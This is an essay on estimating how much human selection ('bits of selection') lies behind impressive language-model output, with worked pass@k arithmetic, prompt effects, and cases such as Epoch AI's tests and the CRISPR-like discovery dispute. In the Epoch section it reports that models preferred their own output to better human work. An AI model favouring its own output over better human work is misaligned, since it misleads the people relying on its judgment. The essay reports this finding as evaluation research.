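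The bits of selection needed to get good text from a model can also be far fewer than the bits a curator records. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, Janus calls the base version of GPT-4 much more intelligent than code-davinci-002, the older model behind *Language Ex Machina*. One reason was that all four of GPT-4's branches were often technically correct and insightful. If "often" means half the time, and the branches are independent, about 84 percent of single samples met that standard, so reaching it required only 0.25 bits of selection. Picking one of the four would still count as 2 bits. A reader who took those 2 bits as the selection required would conclude that the model succeeds once in four attempts.

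When a model's probabilities are available, the bits of selection can be calculated without drawing samples. Janus gave GPT-4-base the text of two LessWrong comments, and the model assigned about 92 percent probability to Gwern's name for his comment and about 6 percent to the AI evaluator Beth Barnes's name for hers. The same model, on the same kind of question, therefore needs 0.12 bits of selection to name Gwern and 4.1 bits to name Barnes.

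Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, pointed out that Gwern was a particularly easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the forum. A model that named Gwern whenever a comment sounded clever would also do well on this case. To tell whether a model recognizes Gwern's writing or just names Gwern often, a tester would need to use comments by many people and check how often the model names Gwern wrongly.

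### Repeated sampling and pass@k

If a model succeeds on average once in 100 samples, the chance of at least one success in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A 50 percent chance takes 69 samples, and a 95 percent chance takes 299. The base-two logarithms of 69 and 299 are 6.1 and 8.2, so a tester who converts a sample budget into bits gets a different answer depending on how sure of success they want to be. The figure of 6.6 bits, the base-two logarithm of 100, depends only on the success rate.

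People who test models on programming and mathematics usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. For a single task with success rate p, and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate | Bits needed | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |

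With 100 samples, the models in the last two rows look equally good, although one succeeds two and a half times as often as the other on a single sample. A large k helps show whether a model can ever do a hard task, but it hides differences between models on easier ones.

Testers have to estimate p. Suppose they draw ten samples and three succeed. Putting 30 percent into the formula gives a pass@4 of 76 percent. The standard method instead counts how many of the possible groups of four samples contain only failures. There are 35 such groups out of 210, so the estimate is 1 − 35/210, or 83 percent. This estimate is correct on average, while the simpler one tends to be too low.

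Small tests leave a lot of room for error. After janus posted the result about Gwern's comment, the user eggsyntax tried the same thing with two of OpenAI's other models. The public GPT-4 named Gwern in ten of ten tries and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in nine of ten. A model with a true success rate of only 74 percent would get ten in a row 5 percent of the time, so the result is good evidence that GPT-4 needed less than half a bit of curation. The difference of one try between the models is very weak evidence that GPT-4 was better at this than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

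Averaging over tasks can also hide how much selection would help. Imagine one model that solves every task 10 percent of the time, and another that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an average pass@1 of 10 percent. With 100 samples per task, the first solves nearly every task, while the second still solves only a tenth. Getting a correct answer from the first model takes 3.3 bits of selection on every task, while the second needs none on the tasks it can solve and can't be helped by selection on the others. A tester who wants to know what selection could achieve therefore has to look at each task separately.

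The amount of curation a model needs can also depend on the length of the text. Janus trained a small GPT model on records of chess games and found that it played short games at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player. In long games it made more moves that looked like nonsense, probably because it lost track of the position. A curator who measured the bits needed per move only in the opening would underestimate what the model needed to finish a long game.

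### The judge and the standard

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose the model succeeds once in 100 samples, and a curator approves every good sample but also 5 percent of the bad ones. Of 10,000 samples, the curator approves all 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only about 17 percent of the approved samples are good, and drawing more samples does not change that share.

The curator's records would also overstate the model's capability. This curator approves about 6 percent of samples, so finding one to approve takes an average of 17 attempts, or 4.1 bits. A reader who trusted the curator's judgment would put the model's success rate at 6 percent, when it is 1 percent. An overly strict curator causes the opposite error. One who approves no bad samples but rejects half of the good ones needs 7.6 bits, which makes the model's success rate look half as high as it is.

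When the standard is a matter of taste, judges can disagree without either being wrong, and averaging their preferences doesn't necessarily help. *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity* discusses scoring models, which developers train on people's ratings to judge literary quality. It includes the objection that a suit cut to fit everyone may fit no one, especially when someone wants a sample so good that it turns up once in 10,000 attempts (13.3 bits of selection). With that many samples to choose from, a scoring model will find texts that match the averaged preferences it was trained on very well, but these may be nobody's favorites.

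Janus's standard for *Language Ex Machina* had at least two parts. Janus refused to continue any text that did not make some kind of sense, and also chose with "something like a destination in mind," looking for concepts that janus had never seen in writing. Suppose half of the branches made sense, and one in eight of those led toward the destination. Selecting a suitable branch would take 4 bits, but only 1 would make up for the model's failures to make sense. The other 3 would come from janus's choice of what to write about. A curator who accepted any sensible essay would need only 1 bit with the same model.

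Gwern makes a similar distinction in estimating the bits used for the alchemical picture. Choosing, retouching and enlarging it took about 25 bits, which Gwern considers largely wasted, because many of the discarded samples were malformed or missed the point. A better image model could save much of that. Only the bits used to avoid defects are much help in judging the model's skill, because Gwern would have to supply the others however good the model was. No model can work out which picture a writer needs for a page it has never seen. By Gwern's estimate, even a perfect model would take up to thirty rounds of best-of-four to reach exactly the right picture with no other guidance.

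A more capable model can need more selection to produce what a curator wants. Janus found GPT-4-base more sensitive than earlier base models to small changes in the prompt, and harder to redirect by adding a few selected passages that contradicted what it had inferred from the text. Janus could not produce some outcomes at all, even though they had seemed achievable. Someone in the discussion thought better prediction would have this effect, since a model that infers more from the evidence in a prompt is harder to mislead. GPT-4-base needs fewer bits than code-davinci-002 to produce a technically correct paragraph, but it may need more to produce a sudden change of subject that suits the curator.

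### What the prompt adds or hides

A count of picks leaves out the prompt, which can greatly change the success rate. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes how janus got GPT-3 to sort lists of numbers by making the prompt look like a programming tutorial's demonstration of Python's sorting function, so that a sorted list was the natural continuation. With prompts like this, GPT-3 did better than OpenAI had reported in the paper that introduced the model. OpenAI's scores were accurate for the prompts it used, but too low as a measure of what the model could do.

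Whether the model deserves credit for the improvement, despite janus's help, depends on what the prompt contains. A tutorial on sorting indicates what kind of document GPT-3 is continuing, but it doesn't contain the right order for a list the model hasn't seen. If one fixed prompt works for a thousand different lists, the answers must come from the model. A prompt written for a single list could include the answer, and the model would then need 0 bits of selection even if it couldn't sort.

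A LessWrong commenter argued that bad prompting misleads people about GPT-3 much more than cherry-picking does. The commenter estimated that selection can raise the share of good samples from one in 100 to one in one, a gain of 6.6 bits, whereas a bad prompt or bad settings can lower it from one in one to one in billions or worse, a loss of 30 bits or more. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the loss depends on how bad a prompt one imagines. The commenter also gave a realistic example, in which the right answer has a probability of 40 percent at temperature 1 and a wrong answer has the rest. Getting the right answer then takes only 1.3 bits of selection. At temperature zero it never appears, so a tester could draw a million samples and conclude that the model can't answer correctly. The commenter said that some widely shared examples of GPT-3's mistakes arose this way.

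The experiment with Gwern's comment shows the same sensitivity on a small scale. When Megan Kinniment tried it with ChatGPT, the model did not name Gwern in response to janus's prompt or a more leading one, but it did when a third prompt asked it to complete a quotation by naming the user who wrote it. Kinniment described this as playing around, and with so few tries, luck could explain the difference. Still, someone who stopped after two prompts would have reported a failure, and someone who posted only the third, an immediate success with 0 bits of selection. Counting the choice among three prompts would add at most 1.6 bits.

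A low bit count is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a high one. If a model meets a hard standard with 2 bits of selection, and the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the model has the ability. If it needs 20 bits, the model may lack the ability or the prompt may be poor, and the only way to find out which is to try other prompts.

### When a program does the choosing

A program can also choose among samples. Suppose a model produces a correct proof of a theorem once in 100 attempts, and proof-checking software rejects all the others. If the program generates up to 299 attempts and stops at the first one that passes, it will deliver a correct proof 95 percent of the time without human help. This system can reasonably be said to be able to prove the theorem. The model alone still succeeds in only 1 percent of attempts, so a tester should report both success rates and the computation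 used by the extra attempts.

A person who picks the good proof out of the same 299 attempts gets the same result, but the choice relies on their knowledge of mathematics, which the next user may not have. Selection can fairly count as part of the system if it can be repeated without the person. For example, software could replace a clerk who runs each attempt through the checker and keeps the first that passes. A programmer who keeps adjusting an automatic checker until the results look right has contributed human judgment, even though a program makes the final choice.

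One early form of best-of-n ranks samples by the model's own probabilities, so it needs no outside checker. In a reply to janus, Gwern recalled that this had improved GPT-3's base models a lot, but said it did not work with models trained on human feedback, because that training distorts the probabilities. A LessWrong commenter noted that people who use such ranking are testing a different algorithm from people who don't, even if both call it GPT-3. Another thought generating and testing was legitimate if done consistently, but wanted the rejected samples saved to give a better idea of how good the generator is alone.

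Pass@k scores can blur this distinction. On a mathematics exam, the tester can use an answer key to tell which of 100 answers is right, but a user with a new problem has no key. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being right, pass@100 is about 63 percent, because at least one of the 100 is right that often. A user who can't recognize a right answer has to pick at random, and is right about 1 percent of the time. The higher number describes what the user gets only if they have a reliable checker that works on new problems.

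### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Many real jobs have no such checker. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that high benchmark scores have not led to equally large economic effects partly because benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade. They describe how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard expected of human work. In October 2026, the two leading models averaged 65 percent.

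The 65 percent is a share of the points on a grading scheme, not the share of attempts that met the standard, so it can't be converted into 0.6 bits of selection. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Failures alone give only a minimum for the bits required. A model that fails ten independent attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to about 26 percent, so a tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the model needs at least 1.9 bits. After a hundred failures, the minimum would be about 5 bits.

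Hong also found that on research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and that they preferred their own output to better human work. A model that keeps its first attempt does no selection. An expert who asked the same model for ten attempts and chose the best might get noticeably better work. That result would show what the model can produce with an expert's help, but would overstate what it does alone.

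A model's preference for its own work raises doubts about letting it choose. A model that prefers its own plan to a better human one would be a bad judge of whether to replace the human plan. It might still be good at ranking ten of its own plans, since all ten have the same author. A tester could check this by having experts rank the same ten plans and comparing the rankings.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

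In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

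A full record of people's choices could largely settle that last point. It would need to include the instructions the agents received, any changes of direction during the 21 hours, and how someone arrived at this finding among all the others. If each agent had proposed one candidate and a biologist had picked the best of the 950, that choice would count as 9.9 bits. If software had ranked the candidates by a rule fixed in advance, people would have added nothing at that stage. The record would also need to cover earlier searches. If Anthropic had run ten projects and announced the one that worked, that selection would add another 3.3 bits.

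The instructions could matter more than any of these picks. An instruction to search one group of viruses out of a thousand would supply 10 bits before the search began, whether its writer was guessing or already knew what was there.

A record of choices therefore could not show whether the Copenhagen team's work influenced the result. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the objection that the finding matched research the team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Checking this would require records of the training data and of who had access to the transcripts. If the unpublished work had entered the training data, the agents could have found the system without human selection, and a count of 0 bits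 would make the discovery look more independent than it was.
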